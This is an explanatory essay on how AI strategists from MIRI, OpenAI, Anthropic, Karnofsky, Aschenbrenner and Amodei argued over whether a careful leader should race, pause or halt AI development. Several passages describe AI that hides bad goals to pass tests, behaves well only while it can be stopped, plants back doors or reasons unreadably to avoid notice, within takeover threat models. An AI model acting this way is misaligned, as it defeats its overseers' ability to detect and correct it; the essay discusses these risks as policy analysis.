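The 2017 plan posed an easier alignment problem than the 2008 plan, which needed a Friendly AI that could work out what humanity would want and keep its values while it rewrote itself. The AGI in the 2017 plan only had to finish its tasks without doing something terrible, and people could leave the problem of aligning a fully independent AI until the stable period. In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept an AGI that completed one such task with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people.

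A Friendly AI that kept improving itself might stay ahead of every rival, but others could soon overtake the more modest kind of AI, which its developers had deliberately limited. The leader would have to use its AI to stop them first.

MIRI wanted the leader to be what it called an "operationally adequate" project. It would keep its research secret, have trustworthy people in charge, be committed to the common good and put much of its effort into alignment. It would also need a lead long enough to spend substantial time on safety. MIRI didn't think any existing project met all these conditions.

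MIRI also expected that most AGI designs would take years to align if developers left the work until the end. It therefore wanted developers to choose designs whose workings they could fully explain, so that less safety work would remain when AGI was close. It hoped its own research would help them find such designs. If that research failed, MIRI expected the safety work to take longer than any lead a developer was likely to have.

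### Why the leader couldn't just hold back

MIRI used the term "pivotal act" for what the leader would do with its AGI. According to Arbital's *Pivotal act*, "pivotal" once covered disasters as well as good events, but by late 2021 researchers used it for events that settle a win or make one much more likely. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* quotes a stricter definition of a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. In debates about a single AI leader, the term usually means using advanced AI to prevent anyone else from building a catastrophic system.

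Yudkowsky explained in "AGI Ruin" (2022) why he thought the leader would need to do this. If the leading developer realised that its next AI could destroy the world and decided not to build it, he estimated that five other developers would be able to build it two years later, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. If the leader instead built an AI too weak to be dangerous, another developer could still build a stronger one six months later. Even if all the most powerful developers held back together, they would only postpone the disaster unless hardware and software progress both stopped everywhere.

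The leader would therefore have to do something drastic while few others had AGI. Yudkowsky's example was disabling the world's AI hardware. He said he didn't recommend this and was using it to give a slight overestimate of how powerful the AI would have to be. He thought an AI weak enough to be harmless could not stop every other project.

That removed much of the advantage MIRI had gained in 2017 by aiming for a limited AI. Even a limited AI would be dangerous, and its developers would have to align it without the chance to learn from a fatal mistake. Yudkowsky thought that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Without the textbook, he thought they might need a century and unlimited attempts. A lead of several months could be enough with the textbook but would make almost no difference without it.

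### Critch's objections

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), which came out shortly before "AGI Ruin", the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch criticised an argument he had heard from dozens of people, that the first group with a safe AGI should use it to shut down all other AGI projects by force. Critch agreed that AGI could cause human extinction and that somebody would probably build an unsafe one if the world let them. But he thought such a plan would do harm long before anyone could carry it out.

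A company with such a plan would have to hire people who were willing to attack other companies. They would find it hard to cooperate with outsiders and, as the team grew, to trust each other. Once they had a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before a competitor could stop them. Other companies would hear about the plan from former employees and have reason to fear for their property and even their safety, so they would take more risks to get AGI first. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch added that a chief executive would also have to worry that one of these employees might steal the AI and use it for their own idea of the greater good.

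If the rival in the earlier example from Armstrong and colleagues' race model learned that the leader planned to shut it down by force, it might come to see losing as no better than a disaster. Enmity would then rise from 0.6 to 1, and the chance of disaster from 50% to 70%.

Critch also denied that the leader had to do everything itself. He argued that a company would probably develop other surprising abilities before it had AGI, and could demonstrate them to influential outsiders who would help regulate AI. He accepted that humanity should be able to shut down runaway AI in an emergency, but he didn't want AI companies to be the ones planning to build that capability.

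One reader replied that supporters of a pivotal act disagreed with Critch because they were much more pessimistic about persuading the world's institutions, not because they had made a logical mistake. The reader added that "Humanity should do X" wasn't a plan. In the LessWrong discussion of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch repeated that nobody could prepare for such an act without frightening other laboratories. The reader he was answering accepted that the preparations would cause problems, but thought it mattered more whether aiming for a pivotal act would help on balance.

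Critch proposed instead that many companies and states each make part of the change, so that nobody imposed all of it. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded less frightening only because it was vaguer. He said somebody would still have to monitor the world's computers and deal with countries that refused to take part, and asked who would do this and how much violence they would use. Critch hadn't answered those questions, but they apply to any plan for stopping dangerous AI everywhere, including the treaty MIRI later proposed.

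### Grace's case for slowing down

Katja Grace, of AI Impacts, argued later in 2022 that people who feared AI had neglected the obvious alternative of slowing it down. She thought they had a double standard, because they worked extremely hard on alignment despite its enormous difficulty but treated the difficulty of getting people to cooperate as a reason not to try.

She pointed out that slowing down could happen without a treaty that everyone signs. Researchers might avoid dangerous work because they feared the results or because their colleagues disapproved, and countries with similar interests might separately pass similar rules. She also doubted that economic pressure makes every useful technology inevitable. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn the discovery into a drug until 1939, although about 300,000 Americans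 died of bacterial illnesses in 1930 alone. This example shows that economic pressure can be weak, but because nobody was trying to delay penicillin, it doesn't show that rivals can agree to resist that pressure.

Grace also questioned whether AI developers were really in an arms race. In one of her simple games, two players each decide whether to build an AI. A player who builds loses 1 point. If only one builds and the world survives, the builder also takes 10 points from the other. But if anyone builds, there is some chance of a disaster in which both players lose 10 points. If that chance is 50%, each player does best to copy the other. When the rival holds back, a player expects to lose 1 point by building and nothing by also holding back. When the rival builds, the player expects to lose 6 points by building and 10 by holding back.

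With the same payoffs, a player should always build if the chance of disaster is below 45% and never build if it is above 90%. In between, each player needs some assurance that the other will hold back. The payoffs are invented, but they show how a higher estimate of alignment difficulty can give racing players a reason to stop, even if their views on takeoff speed stay the same. Stopping is hard when players disagree about the risk, because one who puts the chance of disaster at 10% will build whatever the other does, and one who puts it at 50% then does better by building too.

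A slowdown could also backfire. It might restrict careful companies more than careless ones. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI might advance more suddenly once development resumed, leaving people less time to correct mistakes.

### Why MIRI changed its mind

MIRI had lost confidence in its own research before Grace wrote. In December 2020 its director, Nate Soares, wrote that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. In late 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone. Malo Bourgon, who became chief executive in 2023, quotes both statements in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024).

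MIRI did not immediately campaign for a halt. It spent 2021 and 2022 looking for more promising plans, supporting some research and explaining its pessimism to others. According to Bourgon, MIRI had until recently placed much more hope in a technical solution, despite the lack of progress, because the obstacles to an international agreement had seemed so obvious. Then its hope in technical work fell further, and people outside the field took its warnings more seriously than it had expected.

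In March 2023, Yudkowsky published an article in *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs. It was the magazine's most-visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Later that year, Bourgon attended a US Senate forum, where Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking participants how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

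By 2024, MIRI's main goal was to stop the development of more powerful AI. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) described the aim as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) said the halt would have to last "for a very long time". If governments weren't ready for that, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later. That December, MIRI (2024) wrote that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely without an international government effort to suspend frontier research.

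Some people at MIRI had doubts. In a dissenting note in Bourgon's update, one of them argued for keeping a substantial focus on research, and expected more from influencing decision-makers at the laboratories and building a scientific consensus than from major regulation in the next one to three years.

MIRI's view of takeoff seems to have changed little during this time. Yudkowsky still expected AI to pass human ability too quickly for people to respond easily. Because of GPT-4, some of MIRI's staff came to think AGI might need few or no further advances in algorithms, but that was a reason to expect AGI sooner, not a faster takeoff once it arrived.

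MIRI changed its estimate of how much safety work developers would have to do. In 2017 it hoped a good choice of design would make the work short enough for a leader to finish. By 2024, Yudkowsky and Soares thought humanity shouldn't attempt alignment at its current level of intelligence. They wanted people to find ways to increase human intelligence first and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. A two-year lead would bring a company hardly any closer to doing this. If the company built superintelligence anyway, its good intentions wouldn't make the result safe, so MIRI no longer had a reason to want a careful company to build it first.

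MIRI gave up on a careful leader because it became more pessimistic about alignment, but it also needed some optimism about politics to make a halt its goal. Between 2020 and 2022 it was not yet optimistic about politics, and it did not have much confidence in any plan. Even in 2024, Bourgon thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but he considered every other plan MIRI knew of even less likely to.

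### What the agreement would restrict

Yudkowsky and Soares took their argument to the general public in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As the title suggests, they made no exception for a careful leader. They also published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* to show what a ban on superintelligence might look like, though they stressed that they weren't policymakers or experts in international law.

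MIRI's governance researchers worked out a more detailed version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposed a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the scale of AI training and ban research that advanced toward superintelligence or made the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using current AI that was safe. Because the members wouldn't trust each other, they would need several ways to check compliance.

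MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the limits in the current draft, based on the number of arithmetic operations that go into training:

| Operations used | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^22 | Members must monitor the training |
| More than 10^23 | No post-training, the further training that developers give a model after its main training |
| More than 10^24 | No training of any kind |

The agreement would cover any cluster with the capacity of at least 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. If each chip managed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a cluster of that size would take about 18 days to reach the threshold for monitoring and about five years to reach the threshold for a complete ban. Anyone using a smaller cluster to avoid the rules would need longer.

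These limits would be enough only if dangerous AI takes a lot of computing power to train. If a small team with the right ideas could manage with much less, as Yudkowsky expected in 2008, better algorithms could make a permitted training run dangerous. The ban on research is meant to prevent this, but a few people working on algorithms are much easier to hide than a large data centre.

In 2008, Yudkowsky had also dismissed giving up AI because everyone would have to agree. The draft agreement tries to address this by pressuring countries that don't join. Members wouldn't have to enforce the ban on those countries themselves, but they would have to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to enforce it. A country outside the agreement might fear those measures much as Critch expected companies to fear a pivotal act. But it would know the rules in advance and could negotiate or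 join, whereas a company planning a pivotal act would have strong reasons to keep its plan secret.

Scher and colleagues acknowledged that the political will for their agreement didn't yet exist. People discussing *An International Agreement* on LessWrong debated whether the agreement needed a plan for ending the halt, and whether a thirty-year pause followed by a very quick takeoff would be worse than gradual progress. One participant answered that anyone with enough control to choose a gradual takeoff now could choose one after the pause, unless the political situation had changed by then.

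Another argument in that discussion was that people should reject less drastic plans only if they hold a very strong version of the view that current plans are doomed. Yudkowsky and Soares hold something like that view. Someone who thinks alignment might take another five or ten years could want an agreement that provides that time and then lets development continue. This is closer to the slower pace that some laboratories called for in 2026.

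## OpenAI and Anthropic on why careful companies should lead, 2021–2023

While MIRI was losing hope in a careful leader, OpenAI and Anthropic were explaining why careful developers should be at the front. OpenAI had said since 2018 that it needed to be on the cutting edge. In 2021 some of its researchers left to found Anthropic, which had similar fears about advanced AI and was soon building rival language models. The companies' case was that a careful company among the leaders could study the most capable models, set an example for other developers and speak to governments with some authority. If it was ahead when AI became dangerous, it could also slow down and use its lead for safety work. Neither company's case depended on one project suddenly leaving the rest behind.

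Most of this requires much less than a decisive strategic advantage. A company can study one of the most capable models in existence while several rivals have models just as good. It needs a lead only if it wants to slow down without falling behind.

### Anthropic's three cases

Anthropic explained its strategy in *Core views on AI safety* on 8 March 2023. It expected rapid progress because models had improved predictably as developers trained them with more computation. It guessed that the computation used to train the largest models would grow about 1,000-fold within five years, or roughly fourfold each year. It put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10%, and thought that using AI to do AI research could make the transition especially swift.

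Anthropic was much less sure about alignment. It thought making advanced AI safe could be anything from very easy to impossible, and described three cases.

| Case | How hard alignment is | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing methods are largely enough | Speed up beneficial uses and help policymakers with problems such as misuse and shifts in power |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it | Identify the dangers, find safe ways to train powerful AI and spread them |
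| Pessimistic | Nobody can control an AI much more capable than people | Collect evidence of this and urge the world's institutions to prevent dangerous AI |

Anthropic aimed mainly at the intermediate case, where it thought safety research would make the most difference. A lead is also most useful in that case. In the pessimistic case, Anthropic would be useful mainly for its testimony. If it asked governments to ban its own main product, it would be hard to dismiss as an outsider that didn't understand the technology.

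Anthropic warned that the pessimistic case could look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems existed, since an AI with bad goals might still pass difficult tests. It therefore said it should always act as though the pessimistic case might be true, unless it had enough evidence against it. But by its own description, nobody should build very advanced AI in that case. Anthropic kept building in 2023 because it didn't think existing systems were an imminent danger, so its approach depended heavily on knowing when to stop. It planned to promise publicly that it would develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if they met safety standards, a policy it was still revising in 2026.

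### Why Anthropic built its own models

Anthropic gave several reasons for doing safety research on frontier models. It said the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and corrects answers according to written principles, which a weak model can't do well. Researchers also need large models to see how a method's results change with model size, and to prove that large models are very dangerous if that turns out to be true. Anthropic added that using another company's model over the internet wasn't enough, because some of this research involves examining or retraining the model itself.

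These are good reasons for safety researchers to have full access to frontier models, but weaker reasons for starting another company to build them, since researchers inside OpenAI or DeepMind already had that access. Anthropic answered that the institution doing this work also had to put safety first and know how to build the latest safety research into real systems quickly.

Anthropic acknowledged that its research might speed up the arrival of dangerous AI, and it generally didn't publish work that made models more capable. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, releasing it only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The delay probably spared its rivals some pressure in 2022, but it also shows how little one company's restraint can achieve, because Anthropic's reason for holding Claude back weakened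 as soon as other companies released similar models.

Critics later said that Anthropic had given early investors and staff the impression that it wouldn't push the frontier forward, and had then pushed it forward with Claude 3 Opus and later models. *Core views* contains no such promise. It says only that Anthropic wanted to avoid accelerating dangerous technology without letting the most careful researchers fall far behind, and it gives no rule for choosing between these goals.

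### OpenAI's case for starting early

Altman gave another argument for moving quickly in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023). He wrote that OpenAI should release a series of gradually stronger systems so that people could adapt and make rules while the stakes were fairly low, and developers would face fewer problems that they had to get right the first time. He thought AGI developers would probably need to slow down together at critical moments. But he expected the final stages of the transition to go quickly even if it began slowly, so OpenAI would have the least time to learn from each release when the systems were most dangerous.

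The LessWrong discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* quotes another part of the argument. Many people at OpenAI thought it would be safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. They believed an early start would make coordination easier and leave less of a "compute overhang", meaning computing power that developers could suddenly use once they knew how to build AGI.

Suppose the first AGI takes 100,000 chips to train. If a developer builds it when those are all the chips it can get, the developer will have to wait for new factories and data centres before training one ten times larger. If nobody discovers the method until ten years later, when the developer already owns ten million chips, it can train an AGI a hundred times larger straight away, so takeoff is faster than if AGI had been built earlier.

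One participant in the discussion objected that there was already a large overhang in 2023, because developers could still spend far more on computing than they did. Anthropic's figures from the following month support this. It wrote that training a frontier model still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, which left a lot of room for growth. OpenAI could reply that more money wouldn't immediately buy more chips, which were scarce in 2023. But its argument would then depend on the supply of chips growing slowly after AGI arrives.

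A year later, Altman was trying to make the supply of AI chips grow much faster. Lovely (2024), in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, discussed a *Wall Street Journal* report that Altman was seeking up to $7 trillion for this. GZERO Media's *Sam Altman’s chip ambitions* gives the venture's code name as Tigris. Lovely didn't believe Altman would get the money, but calculated that even 1% of it would nearly double the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment. He thought the plan contradicted what Altman had written about overhangs. Daniel (2024), in *Sam Altman’s $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics*, quotes Altman telling critics that they could help secure the future or "write Substacks" about why the effort would fail, which doesn't address the contradiction Lovely saw.

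OpenAI continued to expand its supply of computing power. In June 2026 it unveiled Jalapeño, its own chip for running models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI pulls ahead on custom chips* (2026). In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026), published in August, its finance chief, Friar, named ten other companies that were supplying it with chips, data centres or energy. She described a cycle in which better technology brings in more money, which pays for more research and infrastructure.

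An overhang consists of computing power that developers aren't yet using to make AI more capable, so more chips don't necessarily mean a larger overhang. If developers used every new chip to make slightly better models, progress could stay gradual. But a company that uses 90% of its chips to serve customers could increase its research computing tenfold by switching them to research, and it would have a strong reason to switch once AI could do the research itself. Chips for running models would be ideal for this, since the company could use them to run many more AI researchers at once.

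OpenAI's argument is therefore strongest if something outside its control limits the supply of chips. Successful AI products weaken that limit by attracting investment in chip factories and data centres, and OpenAI itself was working to remove it. In 2023 OpenAI had suggested that the most advanced projects might someday need to agree to limit the growth of computing power for new models. Such an agreement would address the danger of an overhang much more directly than starting early would.

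### Karnofsky's fictional company

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote the most explicit account of what a careful company should do with a lead. *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022) imagines a company called Magma, a name borrowed from Cotra, that believes it can build transformative AI within a year. Transformative AI here means AI that could drastically speed up science and technology. Magma has six months to two years to make its systems safer before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable.

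If the hypothetical AI company Magma holds back, a less careful company may go ahead instead. In *Racing through a minefield* (December 2022), Karnofsky compared this situation to a race in which a runner who moves too fast can set off a mine that kills everyone.

Karnofsky wants Magma to spend most of its effort on alignment until it has an AI that is both powerful and safe. He also wants it to guard its models from thieves, share evidence of danger, and make deals with rivals, such as mergers or exchanges of shares, so that they have less reason to hurry. He imagines an international agency that monitors every major project and puts pressure on careless ones.

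Once Magma has a safe and powerful AI, Magma uses it to align stronger systems and stay ahead. The company sells or gives away products that find security flaws before dangerous AIs can exploit them. It also helps the agency detect those AIs, and its products compete with them for customers and money. Karnofsky hopes this would contain the danger without any single dramatic act and leave the world's governments in place.

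Containment might fail, for instance if a dangerous AI could do catastrophic damage even when safe ones had several times its resources. Governments might then have to suppress AI development everywhere, by cyberattack or the threat of war if necessary. Karnofsky allows that Magma might, as a last resort, have to deploy an AI that could itself cause a catastrophe, if others were about to deploy worse ones. In the worst case, his gradual plan comes close to the pivotal act that Critch had criticised earlier that year, though governments and an international agency would take the lead.

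The plan fits a belief that alignment is difficult but feasible within a couple of years. Karnofsky thought AI would still be dangerous if alignment were easy. Even if a safe system took only about 10% more effort than an unsafe one, some of the many developers in the race might not make that effort. He also expected companies to fund the wrong kind of safety, because training an AI to behave well may be enough to sell it, even if the AI learns to behave well only while people can still stop it.

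Karnofsky said he was assuming that Magma and the agency had good intentions and trusted each other, and he warned that a company would be biased towards believing its own systems were the safer ones. Two people who worked through the scenario differed widely even with good motives and a head start assumed, putting Magma's chance of avoiding a catastrophe caused by AI at 25% and 56%. The head start soon looked optimistic too. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* uses the same fictional company but assumes only that it is within a few months of the frontier in early 2025.

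### The cost of another careful company

About a week after OpenAI's statement, Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, argued that companies such as OpenAI were using up the time that safety researchers needed. In 2022, forecasters on the site Metaculus expected superintelligence around 2043, but by early 2023 they expected it in 2031. By that forecast, safety researchers had eight years left instead of about twenty. Alexander suspected that the forecasters had overreacted, but he blamed OpenAI for speeding up AI development.

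He then tried to reconstruct the best case for OpenAI, while making clear that he was guessing at its reasoning. If the careful developers are two years ahead, they can pause for two years now or later. Pausing now would give researchers two more years to study chatbots that say rude things, while pausing just before AI becomes dangerous would let them study systems much more like the ones they fear. So the careful developers should keep going at full speed and save their lead for that later pause.

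If, as Alexander's figures suggest, the race loses twelve years and the lead gains back two at the end, each of those two years has to be worth six of the lost ones. OpenAI caused only part of the twelve-year change, so the required ratio may have been much lower. But the two-year lead was hypothetical, and the leads Alexander could find had lasted only months. Google, Facebook and Anthropic soon had language models comparable to OpenAI's, and small start-ups quickly matched its image generator, DALL-E. A company that loses its lead before the dangerous period begins will have sped up the race without having extra time when it is needed.

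Alexander also pointed out that a company that wanted society to adapt gradually would wait until people had learned from one system before releasing the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November and helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February, and it was about to announce GPT-4. The safety researchers he knew said they had plenty to do with existing models. One told him that the case for going faster had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on.

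The same objection applies to Anthropic. According to Alexander, people worried about AI in the early 2010s had hoped to let DeepMind proceed slowly without competition. OpenAI's founders didn't trust DeepMind and started a second lab, and Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI and started a third. Anyone who distrusts the existing leaders can use the same reasoning to start a fourth. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, additional teams usually make a disaster more likely. But a new careful company could still reduce the danger if it took talent and customers from careless ones, or if its example changed their behavior. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on *Core views*, Matuschak complained that Anthropic hadn't explained why other labs would pay attention to its safety work, or how it would resist its own incentives to speed up.

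OpenAI's main reply was that safety and capabilities often advance together. It said its best safety work had come from its most capable models, though it accepted that safety needed to advance faster relative to capabilities. It also pointed to the stop-and-assist clause in its Charter and said it had delayed GPT-4 partly to avoid accelerating the race. Anthropic replied that staying far behind would slow vital research. Neither company estimated how much time its own work took away from everyone else.

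Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, answered the objection more directly in an interview recorded in July 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. As Wiblin summarises it, he rejected the idea that every developer wants to slow down and races only because the others do. If most of them would race anyway, Anthropic's presence speeds up AI development less than its critics think, and its departure wouldn't slow it much. But developers who want to race are also less likely to follow a careful company's example or make the kind of deals he had recommended to Magma.

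A company that saves its lead for safety work must also give up something valuable later. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on aligning superintelligence, a far smaller sacrifice than a two-year pause. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never kept the promise. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Five people familiar with the team's work supported his account.

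## The 2024 case for a democratic lead over China

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the careful leader should be the United States and its democratic allies, and that they had to stay ahead of China. He had worked with Sutskever on OpenAI's superalignment team and now thought no start-up could handle superintelligence. He predicted that the American government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. By late June 2024, he had also founded an investment firm focused on AGI, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024).

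A government can protect a lead in ways that a company can't. It can stop chip sales to a rival, use its intelligence agencies against foreign spies and turn a technical advantage into military power. Christiano's objection that a company would be too small to dominate everyone else is also much weaker when the leader is a country with one of the world's largest economies and armies.

### Ten years of progress in one

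Aschenbrenner measured AI progress in orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases, of effective compute. He estimated that growth in training compute and better algorithms each added half an order of magnitude a year, for a combined tenfold increase. Developers were also turning chatbots into agents that could do longer tasks. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, four years later, to a smart high-school student. He wrote that another jump of that size would make AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

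Hundreds of millions of copies of that AGI could then do AI research. At half an order of magnitude a year, ten years of better algorithms would make AI training 100,000 times more efficient, and Aschenbrenner thought automated researchers could make that much progress in a year or less. In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he considered whether a shortage of computers for experiments, continued dependence on humans or increasingly difficult discoveries would prevent this, and decided that none would definitely slow progress. Bostrom would have called a one-year takeoff moderate, but it would still leave governments only months to respond.

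The case for a lead depends much more on how quickly automated researchers could improve AI than on when AGI arrives. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, thought the forecast of AGI by 2027 relied on assumptions that needed more scrutiny, but AGI could arrive later and still lead to superintelligence within a year. In 2024, nobody could test how quickly automated researchers could improve AI.

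In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner used the Gulf War to argue that a lead in technology can decide a war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner argued that if superintelligence compressed a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. The leading country might even defeat a nuclear power, he argued, by using better sensors and swarms of tiny drones to find and disable its submarines and missiles.

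At ten times the usual pace, a lead of two or three years equals 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress. Kokotajlo reasoned in much the same way in 2019, but his later correction applies here too. If China could use the same discoveries, both countries would speed up together and the lead would shrink.

### Two years or two months

Aschenbrenner's chapter *Superalignment* describes controlling AI much smarter than people as an unsolved but solvable problem. He didn't consider himself a doomer and had argued against pausing AI. Developers at the time relied mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's behaviour and training reinforces what they like. This method stops working when people can't judge what the model has done. If an AI wrote a million lines of code in a programming language it had invented, no human rater could tell whether the code contained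 a back door.

He expected developers to "muddle through" in two stages. They would first align AI that was only somewhat more capable than people. AI assistants could point out suspicious lines of code, for example, and researchers could study whether a model trained to be honest about easy questions stays honest about hard ones. Researchers could also look for signs of lying inside the model. Once developers trusted these systems, they would put millions of them to work aligning the next ones.

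Aschenbrenner was optimistic about aligning early AGI but frightened by how little time there might be to align its successors. Early AGI might reason in English, which would let people notice if it was scheming, but its successors would probably think in a more efficient way that nobody could read. If that transition took less than a year, the first serious failure might already be a catastrophe.

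Aschenbrenner therefore wanted the leader to be able to pause for perhaps six months during the intelligence explosion, or to move much of its computing power to alignment research. He called this cashing in part of the lead, and thought it would be possible with a lead of two years but not two months.

Suppose the intelligence explosion takes each country 12 months and the United States adds a six-month pause. The United States finishes in month 18. If it started with a two-year lead, it has superintelligence six months before China's explosion begins. If it started with a two-month lead, China finishes in month 14 unless it pauses too.

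The United States would still have to be willing to pause, and the rapid progress that makes a pause necessary also means that each month of pausing gives up more. At the pace Aschenbrenner described, two months of algorithmic progress would multiply effective compute nearly sevenfold, compared with about 1.2-fold at the old pace. A government that thinks a few months could decide who dominates the world has a strong reason not to pause for six. Aschenbrenner wrote that no laboratory had yet shown much willingness to make major sacrifices for safety. A government project would have to show more willingness than the laboratories had, even while its own generals were urging it to hurry.

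### Keeping secrets and making a deal

Aschenbrenner believed the United States already had a lead and was about to squander it. He expected that within a few years, Western laboratories' better algorithms would give them an advantage equivalent to having a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. But he thought the laboratories' security was so poor that China could easily steal these algorithms, and that someone could explain the essentials in an hour-long call.

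Aschenbrenner thought China could also build enough computers. Huawei's AI chips were only two to three times worse than Nvidia's for the money, and in ten years China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total. If China stole the weights of an American AGI, the numbers that make up the trained model, it could begin an intelligence explosion without training its own. In the example above, a theft during the six-month pause would wipe out a two-year lead. He wanted the United States to lock down its laboratories before they leaked key discoveries in the next 12 to 24 months, and to build its computing clusters at home instead of in dictatorships that offered money.

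*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight of his main predictions in mid-2026. It rated three as on track, two as open and two as too early to grade. It rated the other, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. That prediction matters for the plan because better security at American laboratories can't protect a lead from models that other developers publish for anyone to use.

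Aschenbrenner argued that a treaty could not replace a lead because cheating would be too rewarding. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. But a country that secretly started an intelligence explosion might be out of reach within months. He wanted the United States to secure victory before negotiating. Once China knew it couldn't win, the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology.

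China would then be relying on a promise from a country that might soon be able to disarm it, and would have a last chance to act before that happened. Aschenbrenner himself expected enormous incentives to attack a rival's computing clusters before the rival pulled irreversibly ahead, and he hoped the offer would prevent such an attack. The offer would have to come late enough for China to believe it had lost, but before China became desperate.

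*Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique on the EA Forum, argues that treating AI as a matter of national security makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes more likely. Hanson gave the same warning about total war in 2008. Here it applies to a plan for complete American military dominance, which China could hardly ignore.

### Amodei's entente

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a similar coalition in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", but his main reason was political. As *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes him, "AI-powered authoritarianism seems too terrible to contemplate". He wanted democracies to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, so that authoritarian states couldn't overpower them and would find it harder to abuse their own people.

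Amodei called the strategy an "entente", and Max Tegmark (2024) quotes it at length in *The Hopium Wars* before attacking it. A coalition of democracies would try to gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and accepting the same bargain. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the upper hand they had at the end of the Cold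 War.

This plan would take years, since the coalition has to cut off supplies, build up its forces and win over one country after another. It would make little sense if the first superintelligence could transform the world in a few days. Amodei's forecasts suggest he expected something slower. According to *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'* (Losey, 2024), he thought AI might compress 100 years of medical progress into a decade, which would be extraordinarily fast but still leave time for diplomacy. This forecast is only an indirect guide to takeoff speed, because AI could become superintelligent in a month and still have to wait years for clinical trials.

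Someone could support the entente while thinking alignment was easy. One reader of *The Hopium Wars* guessed that Amodei put the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50–75% if nobody acted to prevent it, and the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5–25%. Another pointed out that a permanent dictatorship is possible only if humans keep control of AI. If humans have a 90% chance of keeping control, and a dictatorship follows in 60% of those cases, the risk of dictatorship is 54%. If the chance of keeping control is 10%, the risk is 6%. Two people could therefore be equally afraid of what dictators would do with AI and still disagree about racing them, because only one of them expects anyone to be able to control AI.

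| | Aschenbrenner | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Ten years of algorithmic progress within about a year of AGI | A century of medical progress in about ten years |
| Alignment | Solvable, but easy to get wrong in a hurry | Not the main reason for the entente |
| Main purpose of the lead | Safety time and denial | Denial |
| Length of the lead | About two years | Even a temporary lead would help |
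| Offer to China | A deal once it can't win | The same benefits as other countries if it stops competing |

If alignment turned out to be easy, Amodei's argument would be almost as strong, but Aschenbrenner would lose one of his two main reasons for wanting a lead. If alignment took ten years, Aschenbrenner's two-year lead would be far too short, and Amodei's coalition might beat China to building an AI that the coalition couldn't control.

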